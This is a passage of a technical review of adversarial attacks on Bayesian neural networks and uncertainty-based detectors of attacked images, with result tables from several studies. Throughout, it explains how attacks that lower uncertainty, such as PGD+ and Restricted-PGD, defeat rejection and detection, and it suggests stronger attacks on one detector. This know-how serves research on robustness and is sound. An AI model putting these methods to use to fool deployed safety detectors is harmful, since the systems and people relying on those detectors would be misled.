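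An ordinary network trained with a penalty that drives unconstrained weights to zero would also have withstood the attack on the 784 empty directions, because its logit would have stayed at 4. The example therefore shows that averaging can correct a weakness of individual posterior samples, but not that a BNN is more robust than an ordinary network.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in directions at right angles to the data, which improved accuracy on shifted inputs. They note that adversarial changes are generally much smaller than the shifts they studied, so the benefit under attack may differ. In the 784-direction example, giving the weights a standard deviation of 0.05 around zero would give fresh samples logits of about 4 ± 0.4 after the attack. The samples' average probability for the correct class would stay at 0.98, but they would also agree almost perfectly.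 The uncertainty hypothesis requires the BNN to become uncertain when an input leaves the data in those directions, and it would no longer do so.

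## Feng and colleagues: attacks on networks that reject uncertain inputs

A BNN that mislabels attacked inputs can still be useful if it is uncertain about them, because a system can then reject those inputs. To beat such a system, an attacker must cause a wrong label with low uncertainty. Researchers had begun to attack uncertainty estimates by 2018, and in 2024 Feng and colleagues tested four kinds of BNN, including one sampled with HMC, against attacks, allowing each to reject its most uncertain inputs.

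### Low uncertainty as a condition of the attack

Early results with Gaussian processes were encouraging. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that simple thresholds on uncertainty, which nobody had tuned, rejected adversarial examples in many of their tests. A year later the same researchers changed the attack. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, they searched for the smallest change δ that meets two conditions:

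confidence in the wrong class at x + δ > 0.95

uncertainty at x + δ ≤ uncertainty at x

Because of the second condition, any threshold that accepts the original input also accepts the altered one.

The first condition does not guarantee the second. A common kind of Gaussian process classifier computes a hidden score with mean m and variance v and gives a class the probability Φ(m/√(1 + v)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.95 requires m = 1.64 if v is zero and m = 3.29 if v is 3. The classifier can therefore be confident in a label while the variance of its score is high, and a detector that checks the variance might still flag the input.

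The researchers attacked a Gaussian process instead of a BNN because a BNN's uncertainty changes too abruptly between neighbouring inputs for gradients to be very useful. They trained it on 750 examples from each of five two-class tasks, such as telling 1s from 9s, sandals from sneakers, or spam from ordinary email. The attack succeeded every time, although many examples reached a confidence of about 0.948, just short of the target. Requiring low uncertainty as well barely increased the average size of the change. For 1s and 9s it stayed at 0.053, and for 3s and 8s it rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

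They then tested the altered inputs on a BNN that had not been used to create them. Its accuracy fell, and it was often confident and certain about the inputs it misclassified. For comparison, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary network and tested the resulting images on the same BNN. It misclassified fewer of these and was generally uncertain about the ones it got wrong. An attacker without access to the BNN thus does better by developing the attack on another Bayesian model than on an ordinary network.

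Feng and colleagues concluded that different Bayesian models learn similar features for uncertainty, so uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. This conclusion is broad, given that they tested five small tasks and set no fixed limit on the attack's perturbations.

### Errors ranked above correct answers

The attack in Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) changes a network's confidence without changing its predicted labels. It raises the network's confidence in wrong predictions and lowers its confidence in correct ones. It takes one step along the sign of the confidence gradient. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. Accuracy stays the same, so someone who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. The attacker needs the true labels, or a good substitute for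 them, to decide whether to raise or lower confidence.

To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv ranked the images by the network's confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and averaged these rates. The table gives the result for EfficientNet, which mislabels 22.3% of ImageNet photographs. The best, random and worst figures depend only on that error rate.

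| Order of the images | Average error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 2.7% |
| The network's, before the attack | 6.9% |
| Random | 22.3% |
| The network's, after the attack | 55.3% |
| Worst possible | 55.8% |

After the attack, the ranking was almost exactly backwards. A user who accepted only the network's most confident 20% of predictions would have received almost only errors. The attack changed each pixel value by an average of only 0.0026. This is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so the attacker must be able to supply unrounded values. A black-box version, which built its changes on substitute networks, used changes of about 0.03 and raised the figure to 30.1%.

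Dropout was no safer. When a MobileNet ranked images by predictive entropy over 30 dropout runs, the attack raised the average error rate from 9.5% to 62.3%, where the worst possible was about 63.8%. When it ranked them by the variance between runs, which approximates mutual information, the rate rose from 12.0% to 62.4%. The attack targeted the network's confidence with dropout switched off. Attacks aimed directly at the entropy or the variance raised the error rate less, to 58.8% and 45.3% respectively. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the ordinary confidence score gives the attacker a better estimate of the distance to the class boundary.

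An ensemble of ten networks resisted tiny changes better than a single network. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.0005, the average error rate among accepted images was 13.4% for the ensemble and 26.9% for the single network. At a limit of 0.005, the rates were almost equal, at 51.1% and 55.5%. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) later reported that, of the methods it tested, ensembles were the easiest to manipulate and dropout the hardest, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the details of the test. According to *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), nearly all attacks of this kind had targeted uncertainty estimates from ordinary networks with fixed weights.

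### Half clean, half attacked

Feng and colleagues trained BNNs with four inference methods: HMC, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and function-space variational inference. The last compares distributions over the functions that the networks compute, instead of distributions over their weights, and was the strongest variational method at the time for estimating uncertainty. HMC was practical only for a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used the other three methods to train ResNet-18, a deeper network.

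Each test set had equal numbers of clean and altered images. The BNN averaged the predictions of 100 sampled networks, and the system rejected the images with the highest predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues measured the accuracy on the remaining images at every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and averaged the results into one score, the average selective accuracy.

They compared three attacks at the customary perturbation limits:

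- FGSM takes one step to change the label.
- PGD takes 40 steps to change the label.
- PGD+ takes 40 steps to change the label and then 40 more to lower the predictive entropy, without going further than ε from the original image.

Feng and colleagues computed the gradients from the average prediction of ten networks, which they drew again at each step. They chose two stages for PGD+ because this worked better than 80 steps against the label or than a weighted sum of the two goals. The order matters because lowering the entropy of the prediction for an unaltered image would usually make the network surer of the correct label. PGD+ starts from the label that the BNN predicts, so it does not need the true labels, unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's attack.

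Without rejection, PGD cut the accuracy of the small BNNs to between 0.5% and 0.7% on MNIST and between 4% and 7% on the other two datasets. An ordinary convolutional network kept 1.1% accuracy on MNIST and 8.0% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly more than the BNNs of the same design. The BNNs could therefore do better only by rejecting inputs they would misclassify.

### What a score of 50% means

Suppose a BNN labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, and its accuracy before any rejection is 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once it has rejected half the images. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50% throughout. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero at the same point.

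Feng and colleagues give the average selective accuracy in these three cases as 87.5%, 50% and 12.5%. The first and last figures are slightly off because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as images are rejected. With 1,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector that has rejected 500 attacked images leaves 1,000 correct predictions out of 1,500. That is an accuracy of 66.7%, whereas a straight line would give 75%. Averaging over the true curves gives 84.7% for a perfect detector and 15.3% for the worst one.

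Here are the scores under each attack:

| Data | Network | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bayes by Backprop | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
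| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bayes by Backprop | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the attacked half with images containing random noise of standard deviation ε, every score stayed above 97%. The networks still labelled most of the noisy images correctly, so there were few errors to detect.

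### One step and forty steps

Every BNN scored well above chance under FGSM. Rawat and colleagues were therefore right about one-step attacks, and their finding extends to HMC and to photographs, which they had not tested. The scores need a small adjustment because FGSM fails on some images. The HMC network still classified 21% of the attacked MNIST digits correctly, so random rejection would have scored about 60% and a perfect detector about 91%. The network scored 86.7%, which is close to the perfect detector's score.

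Under PGD, ten of the eleven scores fell below 50%, even though PGD is designed only to change the predicted label. The dropout network's score on MNIST fell from 83.3% to 24.6%. At scores this low, the system rejects clean images before attacked ones, and its accuracy on the images it accepts falls as it rejects more, so rejecting images at random would work better.

The second stage of PGD+ helped the attacker most against the two variational networks on MNIST, lowering their scores by another 15 and 21 points. PGD+ was slightly less effective than plain PGD against dropout on MNIST. The second stage made little difference on CIFAR-10, because forty steps against the label had already brought the scores close to the minimum.

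A one-step test cannot even be used to rank inference methods. On MNIST, the function-space network had the highest score under FGSM, partly because it still labelled 42% of the attacked digits correctly, but it had the lowest score under PGD+. Feng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 scores do not support their claim that, on ResNet-18, this method was more robust to strong attacks than dropout and Bayes by Backprop. Under PGD+ the three methods scored within half a point of one another, and under PGD dropout did slightly better than the function-space method.

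### Why many steps end in low entropy

PGD raises the loss −log p̄(y | x), which it could in principle do while leaving the network very uncertain. If the true label had probability 0.001 and the other nine digits shared the rest equally, the loss would be high and the predictive entropy would be 3.18 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32.

The softmax function makes this outcome unlikely, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score z_c of a wrong label c is simply that label's current probability:

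∂L/∂z_c = p_c

Suppose the network gives an image of a 4 a probability of 0.06 of being a 9 and 0.03 of being a 7. Raising the score for 9 then helps the attack twice as much as raising the score for 7 by the same amount. The attack therefore makes 9 more probable, and the next gradient favours 9 even more strongly. After many steps, one wrong label usually has nearly all the probability.

Entropy first rises along this path and then falls. Take an image for which only two labels matter:

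| Stage | True label | Wrong label | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 bits |
| At the class boundary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| After many steps | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.01 bits |

FGSM may stop near the middle row, while PGD carries on and ends with less entropy than the clean image had.

A BNN complicates this because its sampled networks can predict different wrong labels. If half of them predict with probability 1 that the altered 4 is a 9, and the other half that it is a 7, the true label has zero probability and the loss is at its maximum, but the predictive entropy is 1 bit. Making the networks agree on one wrong label would not raise the loss further, so it does not help an attack aimed only at the label. It does help the second stage of PGD+, which lowers the entropy of the averaged prediction, and this may be how PGD+ improved on PGD for the variational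 networks.

### The HMC network that stayed above chance

The HMC network's result on MNIST is an exception to Feng and colleagues' summary of the table, which says that all methods fail and come "quite close" to the minimum score. The network scored 60.2% under the strongest attack, about 30% of the way from random rejection to perfect detection, so rejecting uncertain digits still removed more attacked images than clean ones. On Fashion-MNIST its scores were 47.7% and 41.3%, below chance but well above those of the other networks.

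The HMC network's errors were also less extreme. On MNIST under PGD+, the average loss on the accepted images was 4.5 nats for HMC and between 10.0 and 10.8 nats for the other three. A loss of 4.5 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.01 for the true label, and a loss of 10 nats to about 0.00005.

These results fit the argument that approximations that use less compute make the posterior too narrow, so an attack on some of the sampled networks also works on the rest. Feng and colleagues likewise expected the approximate methods to do worse than HMC. But several details of the experiment make it hard to say how a BNN with its exact posterior would behave.

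The HMC run was very short. According to the appendix, Feng and colleagues trained on 10,000 digits, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 gradient steps of size 0.001 for each sample. That is about 4,000 gradient steps in total, whereas Izmailov and colleagues sometimes needed tens of thousands for one sample. With the usual settings for the simulated particle's speed, 20 steps of 0.001 move a typical weight by about 0.02. If successive moves were independent, a weight would end up only about 0.2 from where it started over the 100 samples they kept, so these samples may cover only a small part of the posterior. Feng and colleagues also report an accuracy of around 96% in the appendix but 99.3% in the table of results, so the appendix may describe a different run from the one that produced the results.

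The attack on the HMC network may also have been too weak. Feng and colleagues found no need for more than ten sampled networks per gradient, because ten were enough to break every BNN's accuracy. But ten networks represent the full average less well when the sampled networks differ more, so a larger number might have lowered the HMC score on MNIST further.

Feng and colleagues did not test mutual information in these attacks. They used predictive entropy both to reject inputs and as the target of PGD+, because they had found no advantage in epistemic uncertainty. They support this with their re-analysis of Smith and Gal's dropout network on cats and dogs. HMC samples disagree more than dropout runs, so mutual information could be more useful for HMC, but an attacker could also lower it directly. Feng and colleagues leave the robustness of larger HMC networks as an open question, because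 sampling them takes a supercomputer.

### Making foreign images look familiar

BNNs are often used to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes they were trained on. Feng and colleagues attacked this use too. They mixed each network's test images with an equal number of foreign ones: clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for the Fashion-MNIST networks and photographs of house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks. A foreign image has no correct label, so every one that the system accepts counts as an error. They altered only the foreign images, within the usual ε, and aimed only to lower the network's uncertainty.

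| Network and foreign images | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothing: HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, clothing: dropout | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, clothing: Bayes by Backprop | 83.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, clothing: function-space | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers: dropout | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers: Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 73.0% | 15.3% |
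| CIFAR-10, house numbers: function-space | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

Before the attack, the MNIST networks separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. After 40 steps of PGD, the CIFAR-10 networks scored almost as badly as possible, which means that nearly every house number had lower predictive entropy than nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

The HMC network was again the exception, with 47.2% on MNIST and 45.1% on Fashion-MNIST. Feng and colleagues call this worse than random rejection. But a network that mislabels some test images would score slightly below 50% even if it rejected inputs at random, about 49.6% on MNIST and 46.2% on Fashion-MNIST. The HMC scores are at most slightly more than one standard error below these figures, if the quoted margins are standard errors, so the attack seems to have made the detector about as good as random rejection, not worse.

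For these three approximations, a BNN's low uncertainty does not mean that an input is near the training data. A house number whose pixel values have changed by at most 8/255 is still a house number, and CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles. The image's density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 images is therefore about as low after the change as before it, but the network's uncertainty goes from mostly high to lower than for real CIFAR-10 images.

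### Later attacks and newer networks

There appears to be no published replication of the HMC experiments, but work on variational BNNs has mostly been consistent with Feng and colleagues' findings. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* treats their two-stage attack as a heuristic and derives a more general one, in which the attacker specifies a target for the BNN's whole predictive distribution. The attacker chooses a target with all the probability on one label to make the network certain, or with equal probability on every label to make it uncertain. The attack then adjusts the input to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the BNN's prediction.

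The test network had only two hidden layers of ten units each. The changes that stopped it from separating digits from notMNIST letters had a Euclidean norm of 0.5. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, this is less than 0.02 per pixel, compared with the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed on MNIST.

In the same paper, uncertainty was hard to manipulate in a Bayesian linear regression with ten data points. The attack could not double the predictive standard deviation at an input among the data without moving the input far away from them, because this model's variance depends directly on where the data are. However, this attacker wanted more uncertainty. An attacker who wants less has to move the input towards the data in linear regression, but may not need to in a neural network, as the house-number results show.

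In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) tried to defend variational BNNs by training them on MNIST against a random mixture of attacks. Under 50 steps of PGD with a total distance of 2, accuracy was 70% for a BNN trained this way, 14% for one trained against one-step attacks alone and 6% for an undefended one. They also used a version of PGD+, but its second stage raises the entropy of digits instead of lowering it, so the results are not comparable with those of Feng and colleagues. The undefended BNN kept 53% accuracy under this version, compared with 6% under plain PGD, presumably because raising the entropy pulled many digits back towards the class boundary and some of them across it.

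Training on attacked images also changes what the network's uncertainty means. Feng and colleagues point out that the posterior is then no longer the posterior given the original data, and they call for a defence that keeps the Bayesian inference intact.

An attacker can also change a model's uncertainty by altering its training set. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) raised or lowered a regression model's uncertainty about its slope by deleting some training examples and repeating others.

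Evaluations of newer methods have not always used strong attacks. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) presents a more efficient way to obtain many sampled networks from one pretrained network and reports better robustness on CIFAR-10, but against FGSM, a weak attack. *USAD* (2026) detects BIM and AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, almost perfectly at the larger perturbation limits it tests. Both attacks are designed to change the classifier's label, so these scores do not measure how well the detector would work against an attack that also targets its uncertainty.

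However, a recent paper, *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, reports that dropout uncertainty on photographs of faces rose under BIM and PGD as well as FGSM, so many-step attacks do not always end in low entropy. They can stop near a class boundary if the perturbation limit is small or the attack takes few steps. An attacker who wants to evade the detector can add a stage like the second half of PGD+.

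## Detectors trained to be uncertain on perturbed inputs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a BNN on clean data and hoped that its uncertainty would rise under attack. Grosse and colleagues had shown by 2018 that an attacker could prevent this rise, and Feng and colleagues later confirmed it for several kinds of BNN. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced *LiBRe* (Lightweight Bayesian Refinement), which fine-tunes a trained network so that its uncertainty rises when an image contains added noise.

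### Twenty copies of the last block

LiBRe keeps a single value for each weight in most of the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, only the last block of layers before the output layer is Bayesian. LiBRe makes 20 copies of this block and treats them as equally probable samples from the posterior. An image passes once through the shared layers and then through all 20 copies, so LiBRe is only slightly slower than the original network.

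The copies start out identical. Fine-tuning makes them differ by assigning each training image to one copy at random. The detector then measures how much the copies' outputs vary:

U(x) = (1/(T − 1)) · ( Σₜ ‖zₜ‖² − T · ‖z̄‖² )

Here zₜ is the list of features that copy t computes, z̄ is their average and T is 20. Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector used nearly the same formula, but applied it to class probabilities instead of features.

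At each training step, LiBRe also adds uniform random noise to the images. The largest possible change to a pixel value varies from step to step between 8/255 and 32/255. LiBRe runs each noisy image through two different copies of the block and adjusts the weights to increase

min( ‖z₁ − z₂‖², γ )

This pushes the two copies to disagree about noisy images, up to a cap γ. Deng and colleagues set γ to 0.5 on ImageNet because the variance for normal photographs was usually lower. The standard classification loss on clean images keeps the copies accurate.

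They used noise instead of actual attacks so that the detector would not depend on any particular attack. They argue that uniform noise includes every adversarial change of the same size. Any such change could occur by chance, but a photograph has around 150,000 pixel values at ResNet-50's usual input size, so a random draw will practically never resemble the result of an attack. The 20 million random points in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment missed every error on the spheres for the same reason.

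Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term moves the network slightly away from the true posterior. The term also makes the detector treat noise as a sign of attack, although classifiers often label noisy images correctly. The paper's tests compare attacked images with clean ones, so they do not measure how many harmless noisy images the detector would reject.

### Near-perfect detection, until the attack changes

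Fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, which was 76.13% before and 76.19% after. The table gives the AUC for telling attacked photographs from clean ones at ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The variational network uses independent normal distributions, as in Bayes by Backprop. DIM, the diverse inputs method, applies a random transformation to the image before computing each gradient. The attack in the last column is designed to lower LiBRe's uncertainty as well as change the label.

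| Attack | Dropout | Variational | LiBRe | LiBRe, attack also lowers uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.607 | 0.102 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| MIM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.163 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| DIM | 0.628 | 0.298 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LiBRe scored at least 0.98 against attacks aimed only at the label. It did about as well on face recognition, and scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on object detection. When Deng and colleagues built the attacks on a different network, ResNet-152, LiBRe still scored at least 0.98, while dropout scored between 0.61 and 0.72.

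Much of the improvement comes from the noise term. Adding it to the variational network's training raised its AUC from 0.102 to 0.986 under FGSM and from 0.298 to 0.992 under DIM. The way the copies were trained also mattered, since LiBRe's AUC under FGSM fell to 0.433 when all the images in a batch went to the same copy.

Dropout and the variational network did better here against many-step attacks than against FGSM, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found. The measure of uncertainty explains the difference. When Deng and colleagues used the variance of the class probabilities instead of the variance of the features, dropout's AUC under PGD fell from 1.000 to 0.049, and LiBRe's fell from 0.994 to 0.361. The sampled networks therefore predicted the same wrong label but computed different features. Deng and colleagues suggest that the softmax output discards information that the features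 retain. Many-step attacks may also push the features to extreme values, which would increase their variance. If the features of two sampled networks always differ by 10%, tripling the size of the features makes the squared difference nine times as large.

An attacker who knows about the feature variance can reduce it. For four of the six attacks in the last column, the AUC is below 0.24, so attacked photographs usually had lower feature variance than clean ones. FGSM and DIM still failed to evade the detector, but an attacker can choose one of the other four. Deng and colleagues write that a detector's worst case matters more than its average, and LiBRe's worst case here is an AUC of 0.036. They do not report how often these attacks still changed the label, which matters because an image that keeps its correct label does no harm if the detector accepts it.

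They conclude that LiBRe would probably fail against an attacker with full knowledge of it, but is strong enough if its design stays secret. They propose adding adversarial training in future work.

### Comparing the distributions of hidden activations

Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, also examined the network's hidden layers instead of its predictions. The first author is Yao Li, not the Li who worked on density with Bradshaw and Sharma. Their detector, BATER, uses a variational BNN whose weights have independent normal distributions. The BNN is trained only on unaltered images, while the small classifier that uses its hidden-layer outputs is trained on attacks.

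Suppose the BNN labels an image as a car. BATER runs the image through the network four times, each time with newly sampled weights, and collects the activations of a hidden layer. It then measures the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of these activations and the distribution for real training images of cars. For two equally long lists of numbers, this distance is the average absolute difference between corresponding entries after both lists are sorted. The lists 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 5 are a distance of 1 apart. The method ignores which unit produced which value. A logistic regression combines the distances from several layers into one score.

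Yao Li and colleagues trained the logistic regression on attacked versions of a fifth of the test images and tested it on the rest. They also chose the layers separately for each attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, they used layers 39, 42 and 43 against PGD but layers 4 and 7 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The results therefore depend on the defender knowing which attack to expect.

Random weights greatly improved detection. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, the AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 with the BNN and from 0.41 to 0.73 with an ordinary network of the same design, depending on the class that the attack made the network assign. The researchers give a proof that random weights increase the distance between the activations for clean and attacked inputs if the perturbation is small enough for a linear approximation. But random weights also spread out the activations for clean inputs,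 so a larger distance does not guarantee better detection.

They considered the detector too hard to attack through its gradients, because it samples distributions and computes distances between them. Instead, they noticed that PGD made the hidden activations more spread out than usual, and designed an attack that reduces the spread. Restricted-PGD raises the classification loss L while keeping the network's final scores f close together:

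minimise −L(x′, y) + λ · Σ |fᵢ − fⱼ|, summed over all pairs of classes

The table gives the share of attacked images that BATER detected at three false-alarm rates (the share of clean images it rejected).

| Data | Attack | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 0.989 | 73.3% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | Restricted-PGD | 0.945 | 51.9% | 73.9% | 85.1% |
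| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.971 | 81.3% | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Restricted-PGD | 0.893 | 0.2% | 32.1% | 60.6% |
| Part of ImageNet | PGD | 0.976 | 72.9% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
| Part of ImageNet | Restricted-PGD | 0.915 | 22.1% | 60.7% | 78.5% |

Restricted-PGD cut detection on CIFAR-10 from 81.3% to 0.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, though the AUC of 0.893 looks respectable and Yao Li and colleagues call the result "not bad". A stronger attack is probably possible, because Restricted-PGD never uses the detector's score. An attacker could minimise the Wasserstein distance directly, since in one dimension computing it takes only sorting and subtraction, which standard software can differentiate.

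### Training on a distribution of attacks

LiBRe trains a network to be uncertain about altered images. Arce and colleagues instead train a BNN to label them correctly. Their framework represents the attacker as a random process p(x′ | x, θ), the probability that an input x reaches a classifier with weights θ in the altered form x′. The training data then affect the posterior through an average over possible attacks:

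p(y | x, θ) = average of p(y | x′, θ) over x′ drawn from p(x′ | x, θ)

If the attacker always makes the single worst change and the network has only one set of weights, this becomes ordinary adversarial training.

The same framework covers purification. Given an input x′, the system treats each training image as a possible original and weights it by the probability that the attacker would have turned it into x′. It then uses these weights to average the BNN's predictions for the training images. Each prediction requires the whole training set and a formula for the attack probabilities, which usually isn't available for many-step attacks.

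The table gives accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can move an image a Euclidean distance of 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if the change is spread evenly.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Attack that only raises entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 89% |
| Training on one-step attacks | 87% | 14% | 79% |
| Training on one-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% | 93% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% |
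| Training on attacks from a second network | 96% | 60% | 93% |
| Purification, best version | 89% | 81% | 88% |

Adding random noise to the one-step attacks during training raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. The second network learned to generate attacks during training, so the defender did not have to specify any. Purification had the highest accuracy under PGD, at 81%, but lowered accuracy on clean digits. PixelDefend's accuracy also looked high until other researchers found a better attack, so the 81% needs to be tested against stronger attacks too.

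Training improved the network's labels more than it improved its uncertainty on the digits it still misclassified. For the BNN trained on a mixture of attacks, the average loss under PGD was 2.88 nats. If the 70% of digits it labelled correctly contributed little to this, the other 30% had an average loss of about 9 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001 for the true label.

In a separate test of rejection, Arce and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing, had the BNN reject the half with the highest predictive entropy, and measured accuracy on the rest. They attacked the digits to change their labels and raise their entropy, and the clothing to lower its entropy. The BNNs trained on a mixture of attacks or against a second network did better than purification at every strength of attack. This is evidence that training can help a BNN separate familiar images from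 unfamiliar ones under attack. It does not show that the BNN would reject a misclassified digit, because the attack raised the digits' entropy instead of keeping it low to avoid rejection.

### Face attributes and vision-language models

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, first released in October 2025, is more optimistic about the uncertainty of networks that were not trained to be uncertain on perturbed inputs. In its tests on a network that recognises attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset, attacks that limited the largest change to any pixel cut accuracy from 89.7% to 23.7% with FGSM, 0.5% with BIM and 0% with PGD. The results table describes dropout uncertainty in words, as "stable" on clean images and a "sharp rise" under attack. Without detection rates or false-alarm rates, these results do not show how well an uncertainty threshold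 would detect attacks. None of the three attacks is designed to keep uncertainty low.

No published work appears to test a BNN's uncertainty against adaptive attacks on a large vision-language model. In the closest recent work, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) study models like CLIP. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and classifies the image by comparing its scores for phrases such as "a photo of a ship". They warn that an attacked image can still receive a confident prediction and plausible scores, so they use the model's confidence only as a baseline for evaluating their detector.

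Their detector compares the image with a fixed set of general phrases that do not name the classes. One of its measurements is the entropy of the scores across seven broad categories of phrase. Another is how far the scores s in a category lie from their average s̄ on clean images:

R(x) = (s − s̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s̄)

Here Σ is the covariance of the clean scores. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, R is high exactly where their density is low. The detector therefore combines a form of entropy with a form of density, much as Feinman and colleagues combined dropout uncertainty with density in 2017. It also measures how much the scores change when the image is transformed slightly.

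A small network learns to recognise attacks from these measurements. Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that it worked well on the attacks it had trained on and kept much of its performance on others. An ordinary attack is designed to change only the scores for the class names, but it does so by altering the model's internal representation of the image, which can also change the scores for the general phrases. The detector relies on these side effects. An adaptive attack could try to suppress them, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. They present their method as a complementary signal, not a complete defence.

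### From a detector to a classifier

Researchers often turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely related. He calls a detector robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels every altered version within ε/2 correctly:

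1. Run the detector on the altered image x′. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find another accepted image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust on x, so the label it gives that image must be correct.

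Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped copies but correct only one.

The relation also holds in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust within ε/2, a detector can reject x′ whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an x′ that is at distance ε from x and has the wrong label. The image halfway between them would have both the wrong label, because every image within ε/2 of x′ has it, and the right label, because the classifier is robust around x. This is impossible, so the detector must reject x′. It may also reject clean images, but only those on which the classifier is not robust.

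In practice, the search in the second step takes far too much computation. The construction is useful mainly as a check on published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a slow classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, when the best classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, estimating their robust accuracy as at least

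100% − false alarms − missed attacks − errors on clean images

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier far better than any known. The CIFAR-10 results for one of these, the detector by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, implied 80% accuracy at a perturbation size of 13/255, compared with 44% for the best classifier. Feinman and colleagues' detector implied 43% accuracy in a setting where the best classifier reached 36%.

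The same check works for the two detectors described above:

- **LiBRe.** An AUC of A guarantees a threshold at which the rates of false alarms and missed attacks add up to at most √(2(1 − A)). For LiBRe's 0.994 under PGD, this is 11%. With 24% errors on clean photographs, robust accuracy would be at least 65% at 16/255, which implies a classifier with 65% accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 30% at the smaller limit of 5/255.
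- **BATER.** On CIFAR-10 under FGSM at ε = 0.08, it caught 99.1% of attacks at 5% false alarms. With 7.7% errors on clean images, this implies 86% accuracy at 0.04, where the best classifier had about 59%. Its result under PGD at ε = 0.03 implies only 75% at 0.015, slightly below the best classifier.

LiBRe's results no longer imply a breakthrough once the attack also lowers uncertainty. BATER's claim passed the check under PGD but still failed, because Restricted-PGD broke the detector at the same ε.

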